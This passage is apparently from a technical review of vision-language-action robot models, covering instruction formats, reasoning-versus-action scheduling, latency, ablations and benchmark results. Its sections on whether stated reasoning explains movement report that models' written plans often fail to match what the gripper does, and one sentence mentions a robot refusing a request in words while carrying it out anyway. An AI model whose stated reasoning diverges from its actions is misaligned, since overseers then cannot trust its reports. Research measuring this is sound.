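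There were too few trials to show much. If a video made no difference and two of the six trials succeeded, both successes would fall in the video group one time in five. The plug result is also uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues give 2 of 3 in their table and 0 of 3 in their text. The table is probably right, since they also write that recorded movements gave the highest success on both tasks.

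With a goal picture, GPT-Policy arranged blocks in a T shape and fruit in a given layout in all six trials, but no success count was reported for the same tasks without the picture. The robot's two arms also collided repeatedly. A better example gives the model more information about the task, but it does not add a check for collisions.

### Choosing between text, a picture and a demonstration

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, compared forms of instruction by testing GPT-6 Astra on five difficult simulated tasks, with ten trials per task for each form. The examples came from successful runs of the same task in a modified scene.

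| Added to the basic instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| First and last frames | 46% |
| Video frames | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Recorded movements and first and last frames | 66% |
| Recorded movements and video frames | 82% |
| Recorded movements and written steps | 82% |
| All three: movements, video frames and written steps | 86% |

With 50 trials per row, differences of a few points mean little, so the last three rows are practically tied. The low score for first and last frames could partly be chance. Another plausible reason is that the final frame showed a somewhat different scene, so the model had to guess which differences were part of the goal. π0.7's subgoal images avoid this problem because the world model generates them from the current camera view.

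In one task, the robot had to take a bowl from a cabinet drawer. Without an example, it chose a different bowl, on top of the cabinet. With video frames, it chose the right bowl, but the cabinet blocked its approach. With written steps, it chose both the right bowl and a workable approach.

The next table applies these findings to an example request to tuck in a shirt's sleeves, fold it in thirds and leave the collar on top. Nobody has tested this exact comparison.

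| Instruction | What it specifies | What it leaves open | Likely sign of a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | the order of folds and which parts matter | where to grip, where each crease goes | a neat fold of the kind most common in the training data |
| Goal picture | final shape, proportions, which side is up | the order of folds, how to grip | the right shape in the wrong place, or the wrong shirt |
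| Demonstration with movements | order, grips and paths of the arms | which details are essential | creases in the wrong place on a larger shirt |

Text is the easiest form of instruction to change and check, and a phrase like "collar on top" makes it explicit that the collar matters. But text describes the look of a finished fold poorly, which is one reason Ai and colleagues added pictures to π0.7's prompt. A goal picture should show the actual shirt and table if possible. A demonstration is most useful when the model chooses the right steps but handles the cloth badly, and examples with shirts of different sizes might stop it from copying distances. If the model accepts several forms of instruction, written steps with recorded movements are a sensible first choice, with a picture if the finished appearance matters.

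The forms of instruction that work also depend on the model. A VLA trained only on text instructions may ignore a goal picture or process it as a camera view. π0.7 accepts subgoal images, but its training prompts did not include whole demonstrations, so it might not be able to use one. General-purpose models accept pictures, demonstrations and detailed commands, but may take half an hour to finish a task.

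A robot can fail to fold a shirt because it misread the instruction or because its grip was bad. Fan and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure by counting how often the robot picked the right object as well as how often it finished the task. For a shirt, the equivalent is to record whether the robot went for the correct sleeve, even if it then dropped it. Another check is to change one part of the prompt but not the scene. If the robot folds the shirt the same way when asked to fold it with the collar underneath, it is probably following a habit from training, as earlier models did in the "reverse" tasks.

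## Getting speech, reasoning and movement from one model

Once a model has processed its prompt, it can continue the sequence with a word, part of an image or a movement. This choice has to be made many times a minute, and it determines whether the robot asks a question or guesses, how much it reasons before it moves, and how long it stands still.

### Choosing the kind of output

If the vocabulary includes action tokens, ordinary next-token prediction can determine whether the model produces text or an action next, as it did for the BabyAI agent that sometimes wrote a caption before acting. The software can also force one or the other by ruling out every token of the wrong kind, as it does for RT-2. A model with a separate action head needs some other signal for when to move, because its movements are not in the vocabulary.

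Many developers have the model switch between reasoning and movement on a fixed schedule. In *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a few sentences, produces ten movements, then repeats. BagelVLA's schedule also includes a predicted picture. A fixed schedule is simple and cannot leave the robot stuck in one mode, but the model spends as long reasoning about an easy movement as about an object it has just dropped. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) calls this wasteful. It proposes adding a separate component, without changing the robot model, that estimates how complex the situation is and triggers reasoning only when needed.

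In *OneTwoVLA*, Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose when to reason and when to act. They started from π0 and added two special tokens, one that begins reasoning and one that begins action. At each step, the model receives the current camera images, the images from the last time it reasoned, the instruction and its latest reasoning. It then predicts one of the two tokens. If it predicts the reasoning token, it writes text until it produces an end-of-text token, and this text replaces its previous reasoning. If it predicts the action token, the action head produces a chunk of movements.

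To learn when to reason, the model needs labelled recordings. The group wrote a list of subtasks for each job and had Gemini 2.5 search 32 frames per recording for the intervals just after a subtask ended. On a cooking task, people judged 81.5% of these intervals correct. Labelling a whole interval "reason" would teach the model to reason repeatedly about the same moment, so the label is "reason" only while the text the model already has is out of date, and "act" once the model has rewritten it.

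The model only partly determines when to reason, because it imitates rules that people wrote about when reasoning is useful. Lin and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error training could find better moments for reasoning.

### One exchange, token by token

Suppose someone asks such a robot for a cup when a red cup and a blue cup are on the table. The trace below follows OneTwoVLA's procedure, but the wording is invented.

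| Step | New in the input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the request for a cup, images of the table | the token that begins reasoning |
| 2 | each word as the model writes it | a description of both cups, a plan and a question about which one to bring, one token at a time, then an end-of-text token |
| 3 | the finished text, new images, joint readings | the token that begins action, then a chunk that keeps the arm still |
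| 4 | the question and the answer ("blue"), added after the instruction | the token that begins reasoning |
| 5 | each word as the model writes it | a new plan whose next step is to pick up the blue cup, then an end-of-text token |
| 6 | the new text, new images, joint readings | the token that begins action, then a chunk that moves the gripper towards the blue cup |
| 7 | new images after each chunk | more chunks until the gripper holds the cup, then the token that begins reasoning |

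After step 2, other software has to display the question or read it aloud. The robot then repeats step 3 until it gets an answer. The arm will probably stay still only if the training data include examples of operators waiting for a reply, because the action head imitates what operators did.

The answer stays in the instruction for the rest of the task. This is useful because step 5 overwrites the earlier reasoning, and a later rewrite could drop the word "blue" if it appeared only there.

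In a model like RT-2, the movement in step 6 would be a string of action tokens.

If the text in step 2 has 80 tokens and each takes 30 milliseconds to generate, the user waits 2.4 seconds for the question. A developer could shorten the wait by training the model to write the question first, but the model would then generate it before describing the cups.

### Dialogue and correction during a task

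Lin and colleagues tested OneTwoVLA's dialogue while a real robot arm cooked hotpot and mixed cocktails. When someone asked for another vegetable, the robot asked which of three it should add. When someone asked partway through a cocktail for lemon vodka instead of orange, it put down the orange bottle, fetched the lemon one and carried on.

For comparison, the researchers built a two-model system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro issued short commands and a version of π0 carried them out. They based it on Hi Robot, a 2025 system that divides the work the same way. OneTwoVLA handled all 20 interactions correctly, compared with 13 for the two-model system. In the vodka example, the two-model system picked up the lemon bottle but did not continue making the cocktail.

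A difference of 20 to 13 is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that using one model was the reason. OneTwoVLA had trained on recordings annotated with questions and answers, while Gemini was a general-purpose planner. A fairer test would train a separate planner on the same annotations. Training data did matter. On 20 kinds of interaction absent from the robot data, OneTwoVLA succeeded 72.5% of the time after co-training on 16,000 synthetic image-text examples. Without those examples, it failed to interpret requests for these interactions.

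The results for correcting mistakes are less clear. OneTwoVLA recovered from 8 of 10 errors, the two-model system from 7 of 12 and π0 from 8 of 14. If OneTwoVLA and π0 were equally good at recovering, chance would still give OneTwoVLA a lead at least this large about one time in four.

Google DeepMind still uses two models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a reasoning model that talks to the user, makes plans, checks progress and calls a VLA as a tool. If a user asks for help packing for London, the reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the VLA to pack the rain jacket. It can phrase these instructions freely instead of choosing from a fixed list as in SayCan, but it can pass on only what words can express.

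*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the July 2026 version, which can carry out tasks that last several minutes. The release came with a safety benchmark that tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model asks a person for help when uncertain. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, this reasoning model accepts audio but outputs only text, so a robot that uses it needs other software to speak. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the version from November 2026, still has separate models for reasoning and movement.

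A robot therefore doesn't need a single model for everything to hold a conversation while it works. The advantage of a single model is that the planner has trained on the movements it plans. In the cooking tests, Gemini sometimes output a command to add green onion when there was none, which the action model could not carry out.

### Reasoning before the movement

In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain-of-thought, training a robot model to write out its reasoning step by step before each movement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) recounts the method's best-known result, in which success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when a person's feedback was used to rewrite the reasoning. That model's movements evidently depended on the text, at least when the text was wrong and someone fixed it.

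The VLA in Gemini Robotics 1.5 also writes thoughts before it moves. It turns an instruction such as sorting clothes by colour into a step that takes a few seconds, and sometimes into a simple motion, such as moving the gripper left. The team argues that these two stages are easier than going directly from the instruction to movement, because the VLM backbone is already good at making a general instruction specific and the model only has to learn to turn the specific instruction into movement. The thoughts also track progress. For instance, once a tennis ball is in the bag, the next thought is about picking up a water bottle.

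The robots made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks with these thoughts switched on than off. However, the model tested with thoughts off had been trained with them, and a model trained from the start to act without writing might outperform it.

OneTwoVLA succeeded 87% of the time on three long tasks, with 20 trials each, compared with 63% for the two-model system and 57% for π0. Without written progress notes, π0 sometimes lost track of the current step and repeatedly picked up the beef.

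In another test, the robot had to pick the one object out of four that matched a description. OneTwoVLA succeeded in 78% of trials and π0 in 5%. Picking an object at random would be right 25% of the time, so π0 must often have failed to pick up anything. I would therefore put little weight on the size of the gap as a measure of how well π0 understood the descriptions.

Yin and colleagues found two conditions for reasoning to help, the first of which is a suitable output format. When their model generated both words and movements one token at a time, its performance fell by 4.2 percentage points. DeepThinkVLA therefore generates words one token at a time but predicts all the movements in a chunk together, within the same decoder. The drop is evidence against treating movements exactly like words, but not against using the same weights for both.

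The second condition is training that rewards the model for completing the task. When the group changed the effects of the robot's actions, a model that had only learned to imitate written reasoning lost 32.0 points, about as much as the 31.6 lost by a model with no reasoning. Yin and colleagues added trial-and-error training to link the reasoning to success, but later tests of their model cast doubt on how well this worked.

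### Pictures as plans

A model can also plan by predicting what the cameras will show next. LingBot-VA, which Li, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, alternates between video and movement in one sequence, with four movements for each compressed frame. It predicts the next few frames, then works out which movements would lead from the present scene to the predicted one:

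p(next frames | past frames and movements), then p(movements | predicted frames, past frames and movements).

After the robot moves, the software replaces the predicted images in the sequence with real camera images, so an error in one prediction does not carry over directly into the next.

Removing video prediction from LingBot-VA cut its success rate from 92.93% to 48.31%. This effect is larger than most groups report for written reasoning, and it agrees with the results for UniVLA, which also learned from predicting video. But LingBot-VA started from a video generator, so removing prediction also took away the task that its largest part was pretrained to do. A model built from a VLM might lose less.

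Generating video is slow, so LingBot-VA stops before the picture is clear. It was trained with noise added to the video history in half of the examples, which taught the part that chooses movements to work with unfinished pictures. BagelVLA uses a similar shortcut.

### Answering questions with the same weights

*MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model that uses the same weights to answer questions about the road and plan the car's path. Unlike π0, it has no separate network for movement. Every layer of the backbone processes the unfinished path alongside the words and images, and a small output layer produces the result as continuous numbers. The model still drove well after training on both tasks, scoring 7.83 out of 10 on a benchmark based on human ratings of driving, close to the 8.13 that a human driver's recorded paths received. Further training on the rating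 itself raised the model's score to 8.20.

The evidence for the model's answers is weaker. Huang and colleagues measured how much their wording overlapped with reference answers, and the model scored 0.30 and 0.49 on two common scales that run from 0 to 1. These scores do not measure whether an answer is correct, since "the light is red" shares most of its words with "the light is green".

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested models on cause and effect in driving. General-purpose VLMs beat driving VLAs by 18 percentage points on average, and 7 of the 13 models scored below 55%. The gap fits the earlier results for robot arms, where training on movements often damaged a model's ability to answer questions. Sharing weights between answering questions and controlling movement does not guarantee that a model does both well.

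### Whether the stated reasoning explains the movement

A model that reasons first computes

p(text, movement | images) = p(text | images) × p(movement | text, images).

The model receives the images as well as its own text when it predicts movement, so it can predict the movement from the images without using the text. Developers cannot leave the images out of this step, because movement can require details that a sentence does not give, such as the position of a handle to the nearest millimetre.

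*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose the movement. Text can be functional without being faithful. It can also agree with the movement at every point and still be unfaithful, if the model would have made the same movement regardless of the text. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the text and seeing what the robot does.

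Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA on the ten simulated tasks of LIBERO-Goal. They replaced each object's name with another object's name in the instruction, the model's reasoning, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 attempts.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct | 97.3% |
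| Correct | wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the robot received the same wrong instruction in both. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, so the reasoning text clearly influenced the movement. Before the experiment, the group had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the remaining gap was 38 points. Part of that gap may come from the contradiction between the instruction and the reasoning.

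Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the same model. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, they measured the gripper's width over the next ten movements. The gripper moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and moved less than 2 millimetres in the rest. After the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

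I would put less weight on the cases with no movement, because the text may describe a grasp before the arm has reached the object, or the gripper may already be closed. The movements in the wrong direction are harder to dismiss.

They also replaced the model's reasoning in 100 simulated episodes. The success rate was 86% with the model's own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences is statistically significant. The edits changed between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text described.

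Differences in tasks and sample size may explain why the two sets of results differ. In LIBERO-Goal, every task takes place in the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from language. In the other three LIBERO task sets, the scene reveals more of the goal, and wrong object names in the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues used a benchmark that draws on all four sets, and 100 episodes may be too few to detect an effect of several points. The model's text seems to help it select an object when the images leave the choice open, but it does not reliably control what the gripper does next.

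Other models behave differently. In a test of GraspVLA cited by Trinh and colleagues, the reasoning and the instruction named different tasks. The robot completed the task named in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

Driving models give mixed results too. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to estimate, word by word, whether the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, would turn out to be correct. When the estimate was low, the software changed the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

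new chance ∝ old chance × exp(β × (token's score − average score)).

With β = 15, the value used in the driving tests, a score 0.1 above average multiplies a token's weight by about 4.5. This weighting raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. In the 300 hardest simulated drives, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The model also announced braking more than twice as often, and the car slowed down more after these announcements. Since only the text had changed, the driving must have depended on it. The same method improved DeepThinkVLA's reasoning by a similar amount, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

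But *CausalDriveBench* includes a scene in which Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same even when the reasoning prescribed contradictory manoeuvres. One scene doesn't overturn an average over hundreds of drives, but it does show that reasoning can affect the path on average without affecting a particular decision. Someone investigating an accident would want to know whether the reasoning affected the decision that led to it.

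Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of a model from the Alpamayo family, before and after trial-and-error training, on 200 driving samples. The later version often planned a better path even when a human annotator judged its reasoning equal or worse. The training had improved the driving partly in ways that did not depend on the written reasoning.

Song and colleagues trained separate driving models with and without reasoning and concluded that reasoning is a by-product of planning, not a cause. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that this comparison cannot show whether the path depends on the reasoning text in a model that does reason. A model trained without reasoning may have learned another way to drive.

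Two main proposals aim to make a model's movements match its text. *Do What You Say* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and, while the robot runs, selects from several candidate movements the one whose outcome fits the written plan. Foutter and colleagues instead reward the model during training when its scene description, justification, decision and movement are consistent. On edited images of rare situations, their model responded to the edits 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. Both methods should reduce visible contradictions, but neither proves that the text caused the movement.

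### The cost of writing while moving

Text delays movement because the model generates it one token at a time. In the MindVLA-U1 tests, an answer of about 81 tokens took 2,450 milliseconds, or about 30 milliseconds per token. All the other steps together took less than 150 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 36 metres in the 2.6 seconds the full process takes.

Huang and colleagues offer faster paths through the same backbone. They train the model with words before movement, movement before words, and movement alone, and the attention mask determines which of these applies. The model has no mechanism for selecting a path, so the developer or other software must select one.

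| Path | Time per decision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Write an answer, then plan the movement | 2,594 ms | 7.83 |
| Insert a ready-made question and answer, then plan | 108 ms | 7.82 |
| Plan the movement only | 103 ms | 7.74 |

The car drives almost no better when the model takes the slower path of writing text before it outputs a movement. A ready-made text worked as well as one the model wrote about the actual scene, so the content of the text can hardly have mattered on average, though it might matter in rare situations that an average would hide. If the model outputs the movement first, the car doesn't have to wait for the text, but the text then can't influence the decision.

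Using a single word lets language influence movement with less computation. MindVLA-U1 can predict an intention, such as turning left, and exaggerate its effect on the path, as π0.7 does with its prompt labels. This raised the driving score from 7.83 to 7.92. Supplying the true intention gave no improvement, however, so the gain may come from the refined encoding of the predicted one. In one example scene, 20 intentions produced 20 clearly different paths, which is better evidence that the word controls the movement.

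Action chunks can hide short delays, because the model computes the next chunk while the robot arm carries out the current one. By the time the new chunk is ready, though, the arm has moved and the first part of the chunk is out of date. One solution is to give the model the commands that the arm will carry out in the meantime and have it continue from there. π0.7 tolerates up to 240 milliseconds of delay, which is 12 commands at 50 a second. At 30 milliseconds per token, that leaves time to write at most eight tokens, even if computing the movement took no time.

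Longer reasoning has to be rare or run in parallel. OneTwoVLA reasons at only a few points in a task. The robot stops for two to three seconds each time, but its total time on a long cooking task matched that of π0, which never reasons. Pauses of this length are acceptable in cooking but not in traffic.

Running a planner in parallel avoids the pause. π0.7's arm keeps moving while another network generates subgoal images, and Miranda (2026), in *Google lanza una inteligencia artificial que permite a los robots pensar*, presents simultaneous thinking and acting as the main advance of Google's July reasoning model. But the plan may arrive too late. In Lin and colleagues' two-model system, an oil bottle sometimes slipped from the gripper, and the planner reported it only after the arm had reached the pouring position. By then the robot was in a situation unlike its training data, which made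 recovery hard.

Parallel planning does not require two different models, since two copies of the same model could do it. Lin and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Signs of failure

The same visible behaviour can have several causes, so it helps to log each mode choice, piece of text and action chunk with the time the model produced it. The checks below follow from how these systems work, but only the comparison of text with gripper movement comes from a published test.

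| Sign | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Talks or reasons when it should act | the model treats its latest text as out of date, or a schedule calls for text | force the action token and see whether the robot then moves correctly |
| Freezes | slow text generation, a wait for an answer, or a lost place in the task | find the last completed output in the log |
| Guesses when it should ask | too few unclear requests in the training data | repeat the request with one matching object, then with two |
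| Says one thing and does another | wrong or outdated text, or movements that depend mainly on the images | compare the text with the gripper's movement, then change the text and restart from the same scene |

In the cocktail test, π0 stayed at its starting position. Slow text generation cannot have been the cause, because π0 never writes text. Lin and colleagues attribute the freezing to the model's lack of reasoning and history. A robot waiting for an answer looks the same from outside, but the two could be told apart if a waiting robot repeated its question after a time limit.

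When a model's words and movement disagree, a useful next step is to correct the text and see whether the movement changes to match. If it does, better reasoning should help. If it doesn't, as with most of the edits to DeepThinkVLA, people can't rely on the text to spot trouble. The section on risks covers the most serious case, in which a robot refuses a request in words and carries it out anyway.

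## Testing whether the shared stream made the difference

A model that puts vision, language and action in one token stream can beat an older design for reasons largely unrelated to the stream. RT-2, for example, was also far larger than RT-1 and had been pretrained on web data. The likely causes of a good result are the shared stream, the pretrained backbone, more or better data, and the control interface, meaning the kind of command the model can send. To isolate one cause, a study has to change it and hold the other three fixed.

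| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sequence | whether movements leave the model as tokens or through a separate head | backbone, data, type of command |
| Pretrained backbone | pretrained or random starting weights, or one VLM for another | architecture, robot data, type of command |
| Data | the number or variety of recordings | architecture, backbone, type of command |
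| Control interface | joint angles, gripper positions, or a learned policy's proposals to accept or edit | model, tasks, camera images |

*VLAFlow* (2026) compares four training signals using the same VLM, the same type of action head and the same robot data for every version, with each movement converted to 14 numbers.

The effect of a model's design is sometimes hard to separate from the effect of its training data. UniVLA could learn from videos that had no recorded movements because it encoded images as tokens. Training it only on data that the other models could also use would leave out this advantage, but adding the videos would mean the models no longer had the same training data.

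### Comparisons with the same backbone and data

*StarVLA-α* (2026) tests four kinds of output on the same VLM: FAST tokens, a small regression network and two flow-matching heads. The three continuous outputs beat the tokens on nearly every benchmark and performed about as well as each other. If VLAs worked because words and movements share a vocabulary, the version with tokens should have performed best.

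The weakness may be specific to FAST. *NAT* (2026) trains a model on tokens from a learned tokenizer, then adds a flow-matching head with knowledge insulation, so that both outputs use the same backbone. On LIBERO, the model succeeded 90.8% of the time with tokens, and the difference from its success rate with the head was within the margin of error. The robot also started moving sooner with tokens, after 19 milliseconds instead of 42, because it didn't have to wait for the model to generate the whole chunk. A version with FAST tokens took about five times as long as the one with learned tokens.

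The head in that test still depended on tokens, because the backbone had learned about movement by predicting them. The review *Physical AI* (2026) describes this arrangement as a division of labour.

Choices within the head can matter as much as the choice between a head and tokens. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trains every version in the same two stages, first on recordings from a real arm and then on LIBERO. Replacing a simple head with a transformer gained 0.8 points. Using flow matching instead of predicting a single best movement lost 4.4 points. LIBERO's demonstrations may vary too little for flow matching to show its advantage.

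*VLANeXt Family* (2026) varies how closely the VLM is connected to the network that outputs movements. An intermediate design, with a small set of learned vectors between the two, did slightly better than both a tight connection and full separation.

These comparisons also depend on what counts as one model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* classes π0 as a single model because its action head reads the VLM's tokens at every layer. It uses "dual-system" only for designs that pass one internal vector between two networks. By the RT-2 group's stricter standard, π0 is not fully unified either.

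### The backbone and the data

Removing the pretraining has a much larger effect than changing the output. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trains three models from random weights with the same settings as their pretrained versions. On CALVIN, they completed 1.1 to 1.8 tasks in a row, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 for the pretrained versions. On SimplerEnv, their success rates were 29 to 41 percentage points lower. These gaps may slightly overstate the backbone's importance, since a large network with random weights is a poor choice for a limited set of robot recordings. RT-1, which is much smaller and has no VLM, matched RT-2 on familiar tasks.

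The quality of the pretraining matters too. In the VLANeXt comparison, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL outperformed two older backbones with 3 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the ranking. *VLA Foundry* (2026) also reports better results after switching to Qwen3-VL and keeping the design of the action network the same. Training the VLM further before turning it into a robot model can be counterproductive. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that small LoRA corrections gave a more reliable starting point than retraining all the weights.

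There is less evidence about data. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) compares two training collections and concludes that more varied robot data improves performance, as the π0.7 group also found. But companies rarely release their recordings. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that π0's best results depend on Physical Intelligence's private data, and that nobody had shown that public data could reproduce them. Comparing π0 with another laboratory's model therefore provides little evidence about architecture.

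### Whether the robot uses the instruction

A model can read images and language in one sequence and still ignore the language. Suppose that every scene in the training data goes with only one task. Then

p(movement | images, instruction) = p(movement | images),

and the model can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) measures how far this goes by training a model with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that had the instructions.

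The same weakness shows up when researchers change a trained model's instruction. In one example from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), they replaced the instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with meaningless letters, and the robot made nearly the same movement as before. When the dressing was missing from the scene, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle normally stood. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) named a different object as the target, and in nearly all cases the robot still went for the original one. This also explains why some models had seemed so robust to rewording, since new phrasing has no effect on a model that doesn't use its instruction.

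Later studies found that language does affect these models, though often in the wrong way. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences reduced success in all four models tested, while changing only the nouns usually did less harm. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) examined the internal computation of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both models, it changed strongly when the instruction was empty or gave a different direction, but only weakly when the instruction used synonyms or named objects that were not there.

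Such a reaction does not show that the robot will follow the new instruction. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions on LIBERO-Goal often made the robot carry out another task from its demonstrations instead. The researchers could predict which task from the model's internal representation of the prompt in 34 of 45 cases, but from similarity of wording in only 22. Language was selecting from a set of memorised behaviours, much as it selected from a list of skills in SayCan, although nobody can read this set as they could read SayCan's list.

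Images can also override an instruction that the model appears to follow. *LA4VLA* (2026) gave a model pairs of opposite instructions. The two sets of movements were clearly separate when each instruction came with its usual image, but they overlapped when the model saw another image of the same scene, and one measure of separation fell from 0.55 to 0.05.

A useful test therefore includes several changes to the instruction, with the scene kept the same wherever possible.

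| Change to the instruction | Robot that uses language | Robot that relies on the scene |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | does the same task | does the same task |
| Meaningless text | stops, asks or moves erratically | does the usual task |
| An object that is absent | stops, searches or asks | reaches for the usual object |
| Another task that is possible in the scene | does the new task | does the usual task |

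The last row gives the strongest evidence, because only a robot that understood the words would complete the new task. A drop in success after meaningless text is harder to interpret, since any unfamiliar input might disrupt the model. The new task should also use movements the robot has already mastered, as in the "reverse" tasks for π0.7, so that a clumsy grasp isn't mistaken for a failure to understand.

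### "Claude plays robotics"

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested the effect of the control interface by giving the same models several ways to control a robot. It covered twelve general-purpose models from five companies, and the robots included a simulated arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Depending on the test, the model sent low-level commands, wrote a program to control the robot, trained a new controller by trial and error, or directed an existing controller.

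In the arm tests, each model attempted 40 LIBERO tasks five times each. Under direct control, the model received images and force readings after every movement and replied with seven numbers for the gripper's next motion. Full success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Claude Mythos Preview achieving the highest rate (11 of 200 attempts). The models seldom gripped the object, although Claude Opus 4.6 did so much more often than Opus 4 and 4.1.

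In a second arrangement, a learned policy called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general-purpose model could accept, edit or replace it. Every model did far better this way than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct did without supervision. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it too often replaced proposals that would have worked.

MolmoAct was already good at these tasks, so a supervisor had little room to improve its results. The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct failed every time. On these, several supervisors did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview completed a sizeable share. These results are only a rough guide because there were just 36 attempts per model.

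Even under direct control, a small tool raised Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. With it, the model could move a red cross over the gripper camera's picture and get back which object was there and how far away it was. Adding a picture of the scene's depth hardly helped. The improvement seems to have come from providing a precise distance in a form the model could use.

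Berman and colleagues also tested two supposed benefits of a shared sequence. In one experiment, they replaced the camera images with written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got slightly worse, so a text-only interface like SayCan's hurt even the newer models only slightly on these tasks. In the other experiment, they cut the history to the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. Having the whole attempt in the sequence rarely helped, although the models did use recent turns.

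Controlling legs was much harder, and no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers estimate that balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds. In these tests, unlike those with the arm, the researchers paused the simulator while a model chose its next command.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without a learned policy

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and robotics groups soon began to test it. Astra outputs its commands as text, without an action head, so the instruction, images, history and movements are all in one sequence.

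The robotics company Galbot compared direct control with hybrid control in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In its hybrid system for grippers, π0.5 proposes 50 steps of movement, and Astra either runs the first few or replaces them with its own short correction.

| Test | Astra, direct | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab (one arm) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
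| RoboDojo (two arms) | 13 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 15.7% (from published results) |
| RoboCasa (arm on wheels) | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 | 17 of 75 |
| Robot hands, score out of 100 | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |

Most RoboLab tasks involve finding the right object and putting it in the right place. Astra could do this alone, and proposals from π0.5 often needed correction because it had no training on the tasks. RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots, includes longer jobs that need two coordinated arms. The version of π0.5 used there had trained on the benchmark's tasks. It helped Astra most with jobs such as folding clothes, where the score rose from 40 to 100, but Astra scored higher without it on two sorting tasks.

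If the two systems were equally good, a gap as large as 13 to 24 would arise by chance about one time in 25. The gaps on RoboLab and on RoboCasa overall are too small to mean much. But the RoboCasa gap reverses between tasks π0.5 was trained on and tasks that were new to it. On the single-step tasks from its training, direct control succeeded 7 times out of 25 and hybrid control 13. On the new, multi-step tasks, direct control succeeded 14 times and hybrid control 9.

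This may also explain why supervision helped in most of Galbot's tests but hurt in Anthropic's main one. MolmoAct was already reliable on LIBERO, while π0.5 failed most RoboDojo tasks and left more for a supervisor to fix. Astra is also newer than any model Anthropic tested. Nobody has tried both supervisors with the same policy.

Hybrid control cut token use on RoboDojo by only 45%, from 1.13 billion to 625 million for the 50 attempts. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movement steps, but Astra still had to review its proposals.

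In locomotion, Astra had to describe the motion of a humanoid's whole body with 1,625 numbers per call. It did not reach the goal in any of its five attempts. The last attempt covered 30 seconds of movement and took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The simulator paused the physics during every call. A dedicated planner reached the same goal in 13 seconds and needed about 0.08 seconds per plan.

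### The same model under different conditions

Astra's success rate on RoboDojo depends heavily on the rest of the system. Galbot measured 26% for direct control on ten tasks, and Zhou and colleagues measured 26.9%. The next table comes from a third study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026).

| System | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra writes subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
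| Astra alone, sending joint angles | 9.7% |
| Astra alone, sending gripper positions | 15.6% |
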